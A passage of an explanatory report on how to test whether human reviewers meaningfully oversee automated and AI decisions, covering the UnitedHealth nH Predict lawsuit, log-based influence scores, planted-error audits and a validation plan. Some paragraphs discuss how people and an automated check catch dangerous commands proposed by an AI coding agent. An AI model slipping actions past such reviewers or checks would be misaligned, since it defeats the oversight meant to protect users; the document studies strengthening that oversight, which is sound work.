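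The EDPS is less convincing about the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but often followed the tool's assessment, and the EDPS calls this "a classic case of automation bias". Frequent agreement alone doesn't establish automation bias, since the officers probably saw the same criminal records that the tool used.

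The EDPS uses four conditions from earlier research to judge whether oversight can work. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The last is the hardest to inspect, but Robodebt suggests that an inspector can learn something about it from documents showing what staff are rewarded or punished for. An officer may want to protect claimants even though her bonus depends on how many cases she closes.

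The EDPS also defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions. By that definition, an officer who reads every file but makes worse decisions than the system is not providing meaningful oversight, although she may have much influence. Her decisions might well still count as human under the GDPR guidelines. An organisation that reports "meaningful involvement" should say which of these two standards it is using.

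### The dispute over nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 against UnitedHealth Group and two of its companies, including naviHealth, which manages care after patients leave hospital.

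The plaintiffs say that a program called nH Predict, rather than a doctor, in effect decided when coverage should end. The program compares a patient with earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are a privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. Their plan documents promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care.

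In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the company kept its promise about who would decide. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove in this case that each refusal was medically wrong, and the company can't win just by showing that the refusals were reasonable.

The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that managers set targets to keep stays within 1 percent of the length nH Predict projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. Potter writes that the 1 percent target dates from 2023 and appeared in naviHealth's internal documents.

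An employee's discretion under such a target would depend on whether it applied to each patient or to an average. For one patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours, so she would have almost no discretion. If the target applied to the average over 100 patients, she could let one patient stay ten days longer than projected if others left a total of ten days earlier. She could then judge which patients needed more time, but not how much time the patients needed altogether.

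UnitedHealth denies the allegation about targets and discipline in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. It describes the process most fully in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from February. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work directly with patients and facilities. They may approve coverage but may not deny it. When a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training at the company.

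UnitedHealth says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. The company describes the program as a way to plan a patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home. A spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth business, similarly called the program a guide in a statement to Becker's, which repeated the statement in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

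If this description is accurate, the physicians have the authority, training and information that a regulator would look for. But the program could still affect when they make their decisions, and therefore how long coverage lasts, because UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use it to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care. Suppose nH Predict projects 14 days, the coordinator schedules a review for day 14, and a physician who has never seen the projection correctly finds that the patient no longer qualifies. If the review had been on day 20, the patient might have had six more days of coverage.

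UnitedHealth says the coordinators remain responsible for the dates and set them by their own clinical judgment, and that such periodic reviews are consistent with Medicare law. If so, the size of the effect would depend on how often coordinators depart from the dates the program implies. Coordinators also control which cases the physicians see, so an inquiry that interviewed only physicians would miss much of the process.

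Many reports of the case mention a 90 percent error rate. Potter explains that the figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of denials were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients did so. At those rates, if the company denied coverage to 10,000 patients, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Those appeals wouldn't show how many of the other 9,980 patients were wrongly denied. Those patients might have had weaker cases, or they might have been too ill to appeal.

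A reversal also doesn't show who made the original mistake, since a physician working alone can wrongly deny care. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients who appealed refusals of advance approval won more than 80 percent of the time. High reversal rates are therefore common in the industry and not specific to this program.

The change in denial rates over time is more suggestive. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. But the insurer began using both at the same time, so new staff, new procedures or stricter instructions could have raised the denial rate without the program.

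Comparing projected and actual stays would help show whether staff followed the program. If coverage ended within a day of the projection for 60 percent of patients, staff may have followed it, or it may have accurately predicted what they would have done anyway. Running the program on patients from 2018, before the insurer used it, would give a baseline. A match for 55 percent of those patients would suggest that the program had little effect, while a match for 25 percent would suggest that either the program or naviHealth's other practices had a large effect. Comparing coordinators with different targets could help separate the program's effect from that of the other practices.

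**The evidence the court ordered.** UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrower question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused to divide the case in this way, and in its order of 9 March 2026 it gave the plaintiffs access to much broader evidence:

- policies and staff training since January 2017, more than two years before the insurer adopted the program;
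- documents on the program's goals, including whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions;
- performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about such care;
- projected cost savings from the purchase of naviHealth;
- the work and membership of the company's AI Review Board;
- documents from government investigations into the program's use.

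The court treated changes in incentives and discipline as relevant, so it did not consider the physicians' formal power to decide conclusive. It refused the plaintiffs' request for the program's source code, data and rules. That refusal seems reasonable in a dispute about who decided, because source code could show how the program arrived at 14 days but not what a coordinator did with the number. The court also refused access to the company's general revenue and profits, the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees, and documents about types of facility where the company does not use the program.

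None of this settles the dispute. The order defers the question of whether the company used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a review process that they did not receive. On this theory, a member could have a claim even if a physician would have refused the same care, because the harm is the loss of the human decision.

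By early September 2026 the court had not certified the case as a class action, so it did not yet formally cover other members. A *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the prices it files with regulators, and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. It also required both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines. This reopened the timetable set in May by the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), under which the case would have been ready for trial around December 2027.

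Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over the same program. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case gives Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond to the request for class certification. Potter also describes a case against Cigna, whose doctors allegedly used a different system to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If the plaintiffs prove that rate, they will hardly need evidence about targets or training, because a doctor cannot read a medical file in a second.

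## Validating a measure inside a working organisation

Suppose the benefits agency buys software that gives each officer an influence score from 0 to 100, based on how long she spends on a file, how many documents she opens and how often she edits a letter. If one officer scores 80 and another scores 40, the first may change more decisions, or she may only read more slowly. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure.

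No single statistic can establish construct validity, so researchers test a measure against several predictions. An influence score should be near zero for an officer who signs everything unread. It should rise when officers begin to stop more wrong recommendations and stay the same when only the screen layout changes. Above all, it should predict the results of experiments that measure influence directly. The entropy ratio failed a test of this kind in Dane County, where the judge scored below 1 even without seeing the recommendations.

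### The closest existing tests

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have checked log-based measures against experimental ones in a working organisation, though two laboratory studies come closest.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, tested a measure of how much work people hand over to an AI tool. Software turns a recording of someone's keystrokes and screen into a list of n steps. A language model then replaces each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have taken without AI, which gives a longer list of m steps. The score is

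(m − n)/m,

so a task that took 60 steps with AI and would have taken 100 without it scores 0.4.

Human judges found more than 85 percent of the sampled replacement steps plausible. Scores fell, as they should, when the researchers removed AI-assisted steps from the records, and stayed stable when the researchers only reworded the steps. In the main test, 40 freelance developers built web applications with a time limit of one or four hours. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid score should be higher in the one-hour group. The score averaged 0.451 in that group and 0.308 in the four-hour group, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.018).

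This shows that the score responds to something that time pressure changes, but not that it is correct for any one developer, because nobody observed how these developers would have worked without AI. Its advantage over simpler measures is also uncertain, because the share of code that came from the AI differed between the groups too (15 and 5 percent), though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.072).

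*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared logs with planted errors. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 defects with usable results.

Most of the signals that an organisation might log, including typing speed, cursor movement and heart rate, did not distinguish these 28 tasks from the other 43. Confidence ratings were no better, since the programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79 percent of the tasks where they missed the defect. They made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks, so an organisation that counted extra checks would have classed 92 percent of the tasks as actively reviewed. Many of those checks, such as rerunning the supplied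 example, could not have revealed the defect.

The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But they then had to fix the defects they caught, which may account for some of the extra time.

### Baselines that nobody observes

A working organisation has even less to check a score against, because its ordinary log doesn't include the officer's unaided decisions. It also lacks the outcomes under auto-accept, because of selective labels.

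The unaided baseline can also shift over time. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI may erode the expertise people need to oversee it. Suppose an officer working alone could decide 90 of 100 claims correctly before the system was introduced, but only 82 after using it for three years. With the system's help, she gets 93 right throughout. Measured against her current unaided decisions, the system's benefit has grown from three claims to 11, although her assisted decisions have not improved. An agency that measures the unaided baseline before it introduces a system can later tell whether a growing benefit reflects better assisted decisions or worse unaided ones.

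### Mistakes that are rare, late or disputed

Even in breast screening, where each case has a correct answer, checking reviewers against it is slow. According to *Look how far we have come*, screening in rich countries finds about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, and women return only every one to three years. Audits can therefore take several years to gather enough data to classify one reviewer's performance. If a reviewer catches eight of the ten cancers among 1,000 women, her true catch rate could be from about 44 to 97 percent.

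In other fields, experts disagree about what counts as a mistake. The Houston Forensic Science Center puts mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 such cases, in which examiners compared bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun had fired them. The examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one. However, they answered "inconclusive" in 31 percent of the comparisons where the same gun had fired both items and in 74 percent of those where different guns had.

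The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" as a sound answer when the marks are poor, and it had deliberately included some poor items. By that rule, the examiners made no errors. If every inconclusive answer counted as a failure, they would have failed 225 of 529 comparisons, or 43 percent. The benefits agency faces the same choice when an officer responds to a planted wrong refusal by asking the claimant for more documents. It should decide before seeing the results whether that response counts as a catch.

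There may be no agreed standard for identifying some mistakes. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether a refusal was unfair and an officer should have stopped it.

### Reviewers who react to the test

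Houston began its blind programme because examiners know when they are taking an ordinary proficiency test and may work differently. A separate quality division prepares the mock cases and packages them like police submissions. When a case involves several guns, staff can mark each bullet with ultraviolet ink, invisible to the examiner, to record which gun fired it. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes similar arrangements in five other sections, including toxicology and fingerprints.

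Planted cases can change people's behaviour even when they don't know which cases are planted. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of displays. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and gave feedback on the extra ones, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms barely changed. In a later experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, and the benefit was larger for whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays.

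Letters on a screen are very different from benefit claims, but the result suggests a problem for the agency. If it plants only refusals with a miscalculated income, officers may get better at spotting that error but not at spotting a mistaken identity. The catch rate would then overstate how well they catch other errors. The agency can check for this by planting a few errors of a kind it almost never uses.

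Feedback may have a similar effect. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results after three tasks, and the catch rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Practice may explain part of the rise, but one programmer said the results had made him suspect a trap.

### Changing staff and systems, and shared decisions

A test result also goes out of date. Ghanem recommends repeating measurements whenever the model changes and replacing the planted errors regularly. If the agency plants five errors a month in each officer's queue and updates the system every three months, it gets 15 results per officer for each version. Users can also change which actions they are asked to approve. In June 2026 the share of Claude Code users with a rule approving some commands in advance was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic.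 Approval rates from June and September would therefore cover different sets of prompts, even if users reviewed them the same way.

When several people review the same decision, their results depend on the order in which they see it. Suppose an agency has two equally good officers who review 100 wrong refusals, one after the other. Half the errors are obvious, and each officer catches all the obvious errors she sees and 20 percent of the subtle ones. The first officer catches 60. The second receives only the 40 remaining subtle errors and catches eight, so her catch rate is 20 percent, a third of her colleague's. To compare them fairly, the agency has to plant some errors directly in the second officer's queue.

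An automated check can hide a reviewer's contribution in the same way, or make it redundant. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people stopped 143 of the dangerous commands and the automated check blocked 937. Only six of the commands that people stopped would have got past the check. A tester who is the only safeguard therefore stops about 14 percent of these commands, but a tester working alongside the check stops only 0.6 percent that the check would have missed. Evaluators who score a tester have to state whether the score assumes that the check is also in place.

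### The organisation under examination holds the data

The benefits agency chooses which errors to plant, what counts as catching one and which months to report, and it can do so after seeing the results. Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation could justify any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible one.

The organisation can also influence how many mistakes come to light. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not file objections because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. An agency that hides its appeal form would record fewer reversals, which would make its officers appear better.

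Houston's arrangement reduces these problems without removing them. The quality division is separate from the examiners, but the firearms section's management assesses the mock evidence beforehand and reviews whether the results are satisfactory. The benefits agency could go further by giving the answer key and the list of randomly chosen claims to an outside auditor, and by publishing its scoring rules before the test begins.

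### When the measure becomes a target

A valid measure may stop being valid once someone's pay or job depends on it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Some documented targets push reviewers towards approval, such as the output targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme. There seems to be no documented case of an organisation setting an override quota or a minimum review time for people who review AI recommendations, so the next two examples are invented.

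In the first, an AI system makes 100 recommendations a month and two are wrong. The officer finds and overrides both. Her manager worries that a 2 percent override rate looks like rubber-stamping and sets a quota of 5 percent. To meet it, she also overrides three correct recommendations, probably in cases where nobody will complain. Three claims now have the wrong result, compared with none before the quota and two if nobody had reviewed anything.

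In the second, the agency requires officers to spend at least four minutes on each file. Officers who used to sign after 40 seconds now open the file, answer their email and sign when the time is up. The average review time rises sixfold with no extra reading. Someone checking the log might even take the lack of typing in the file as a sign of careful thought. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers went without typing for 62 percent of the time on tasks where they caught the defect, and for about 43 percent on tasks where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading. But the log would also show no typing if an officer had left the desk.

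The agency can look for this by plotting review times. A large cluster just above four minutes suggests that officers are waiting for the four minutes to pass. The agency can also compare review times with the share of planted errors that officers catch. If the average time rises from 40 seconds to four minutes and the share stays at 45 percent, the rule has lengthened the logged times without improving the review.

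Catch rates can also fail as targets, because an officer can raise hers by objecting to more decisions, right or wrong, or by asking colleagues which cases are planted. The agency could count false alarms, replace the planted errors often, and use individual results for training but not for pay.

### How many planted errors are enough

Even an honest test needs a lot of cases. Suppose an officer catches all 60 errors planted in a year. Her true miss rate could still be about 5 percent, because someone who misses one error in 20 has a 4.6 percent chance of catching 60 in a row:

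0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

As a rule of thumb, after n planted errors with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 3/n. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the agency would need about 300 planted errors with no misses.

Most officers will miss some. If one catches 40 of 50, her catch rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points either way. Her true rate is probably somewhere between 69 and 91 percent. Halving the margin would take four times as many planted errors.

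Comparing two people is harder still. Suppose a colleague catches 35 of 50, or 70 percent. The gap between them is 10 points, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.17.

The first officer could be anywhere from 7 points worse than her colleague to 27 points better. The agency would need about 290 planted errors for each officer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of 10 points. At five a month, that would take almost five years.

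These calculations treat all errors as equally hard, which they rarely are. The programmers fixed only 8 percent of the silent defects in one task and 75 percent in another, a difference the researchers did not see when they piloted the tasks. Officers being compared should therefore face the same errors, and the set should be large and varied. If 500 officers all face one planted error, the agency learns how hard that error is but very little about how the officers would handle others.

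An office's average catch rate is much easier to measure than a single officer's. If twenty officers each receive five planted errors a month, the office has 300 results after three months. At a catch rate of 80 percent, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way.

### A validation plan

Suppose the agency has 20 officers who each decide 100 claims a month. It could test its influence score in five steps.

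1. **Withhold the recommendation in a random 10 percent of claims.** This identifies how much the recommendations raise agreement. If officers agree with 97 percent of the recommendations they see and 80 percent of those they don't, the effect is 17 points, and three months of claims would measure it to within about 3 points.
2. **Have a second officer decide some claims blind**, without the recommendation or the first officer's decision. In the claims from step 1, neither officer has seen the recommendation, so any disagreement shows how much the result depends on who decides. In the other claims, disagreement also reflects the effect of the advice.
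3. **Calculate the auto-accept result without carrying it out.** A copy of the payment system processes every recommendation but sends no letters or money. This identifies each decision and each sum that the officer changed. It doesn't show whether the changes were improvements, so a panel should judge a sample of them.
4. **Plant errors.** This identifies how often officers stop wrong recommendations of the kinds planted, and how often they object to correct ones.
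5. **Check whether the log-based score predicts the results of the other steps.** The agency should choose the score's formula using one set of cases and test it on another. If it tries 30 formulas on the same data, one may fit by luck.

Step 1 can also show whether advice reduces mistakes, but only if the advice affects what happens to the claimant solely through the officer's decision, a condition that Ben-Michael and colleagues call single-blinding. If refusal letters mention that an AI system recommended refusal, claimants might appeal more often for that reason alone, and a comparison of appeals would be misleading.

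Breast screening in England offers a precedent for step 5. Readers take an annual test called PERFORMS on a set of difficult scans, and a national database records how they perform in real screening. *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) matched the two sets of records for 533 of 582 volunteers. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) sorted 447 readers into four groups by their results over three years of real screening. Readers who found many cancers had higher test scores than those who found few cancers and recalled many healthy women.

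The link is real but seems weak, because the published statistics imply that the four groups account for only about 4 percent of the variation in test scores. That supports using the test to study readers in general, but not to judge individual readers.

Some of the weakness may come from noise, which would affect the benefits agency too. Suppose its officers' true catch rates average 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten planted errors per officer, chance variation would limit even a perfect influence score to a correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured catch rates. With 50 errors each, the correlation could reach almost 0.9. With only 20 officers, any correlation below about 0.44 could easily be due to chance.

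The agency can get 300 cases from the same data, instead of 20, by analysing files rather than officers. It would test whether the log of each file with a planted error predicts whether the officer caught that error. It should use only the log entries from before she objected, because the time she spends correcting the decision would otherwise make the log look more informative than it is.

If the score fails this test, the agency can still report the results of the first four steps, but it can't use the score as a cheaper substitute for those steps.

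### Legal and ethical limits

Under the plan, no recommendation takes effect without an officer's decision. As Ben-Michael and colleagues point out, researchers can withhold advice at random even where the law requires a human to decide.

The law also limits which designs some organisations can use. Once the postponed part of the AI Act applies, Article 14 will generally forbid organisations to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for policing and border control, among others. An organisation covered by this rule can't remove one of the two people to see what the other contributes, but it can record each person's verdict before they confer.

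Withholding advice can also hurt people. Suppose the system recommends an emergency payment because a claimant is about to lose her home, and the officer, who can't see the recommendation, misses the danger. The agency could reveal the recommendation after the officer has recorded a decision but before the letter goes out. It would still have the unaided decision, although officers might take less care if they knew they would get a second look. The agency could instead leave urgent claims out of the trial, but then the results would not apply to those claims.

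Sending out a random group of refusals without review would measure the effect of auto-accept more directly, but it would remove a safeguard from people who had not agreed to lose it. Skipping review is easier to justify for small payments that the system recommends granting, if the law allows it and the agency promises not to reclaim money paid by mistake.

### Organisations too small for the full plan

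A common objection is that only large organisations can afford empirical tests. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that these tests require people with research training, may need repeating after each update or change of staff, and may not carry over from one workplace to another. Small businesses often have no compliance department. A checklist is cheaper, but an organisation can tick the boxes for training and a stop button without knowing whether anyone catches mistakes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with empirical tests where the checklist does not give a clear enough answer.

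A small office can still run a rough version of the first three steps. An office where two officers decide 200 claims a month could withhold the recommendation in 60 claims over three months. With the same agreement rates as before, it would estimate the effect at 17 points, give or take 10. That is enough to show that the advice changes the officers' decisions, but not to track the effect from one quarter to the next. Blind second decisions on 20 claims, at 15 minutes each, would take five hours a month.

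Planted errors are harder for a small office, because its staff would probably know who had planted them. Even Houston, with 11 firearms examiners and its own quality division, completed only 51 blind firearms cases in five and a half years. A regulator or a software supplier could instead run a shared test like PERFORMS, giving officers in many offices the same difficult claims. Officers would know they were being tested, so the results would show whether they can catch mistakes, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

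An office could easily borrow a figure from published research, but the figure may not hold for its own officers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people rely on AI advice, warns that experiments with lay people and crowd workers may not represent the professionals who use these systems. About a third of the studies it examined simulated the AI system instead of using a real one. An office that can't run its own test can still report that its officers have the power to change a decision, but it has no basis for saying how often they use it.
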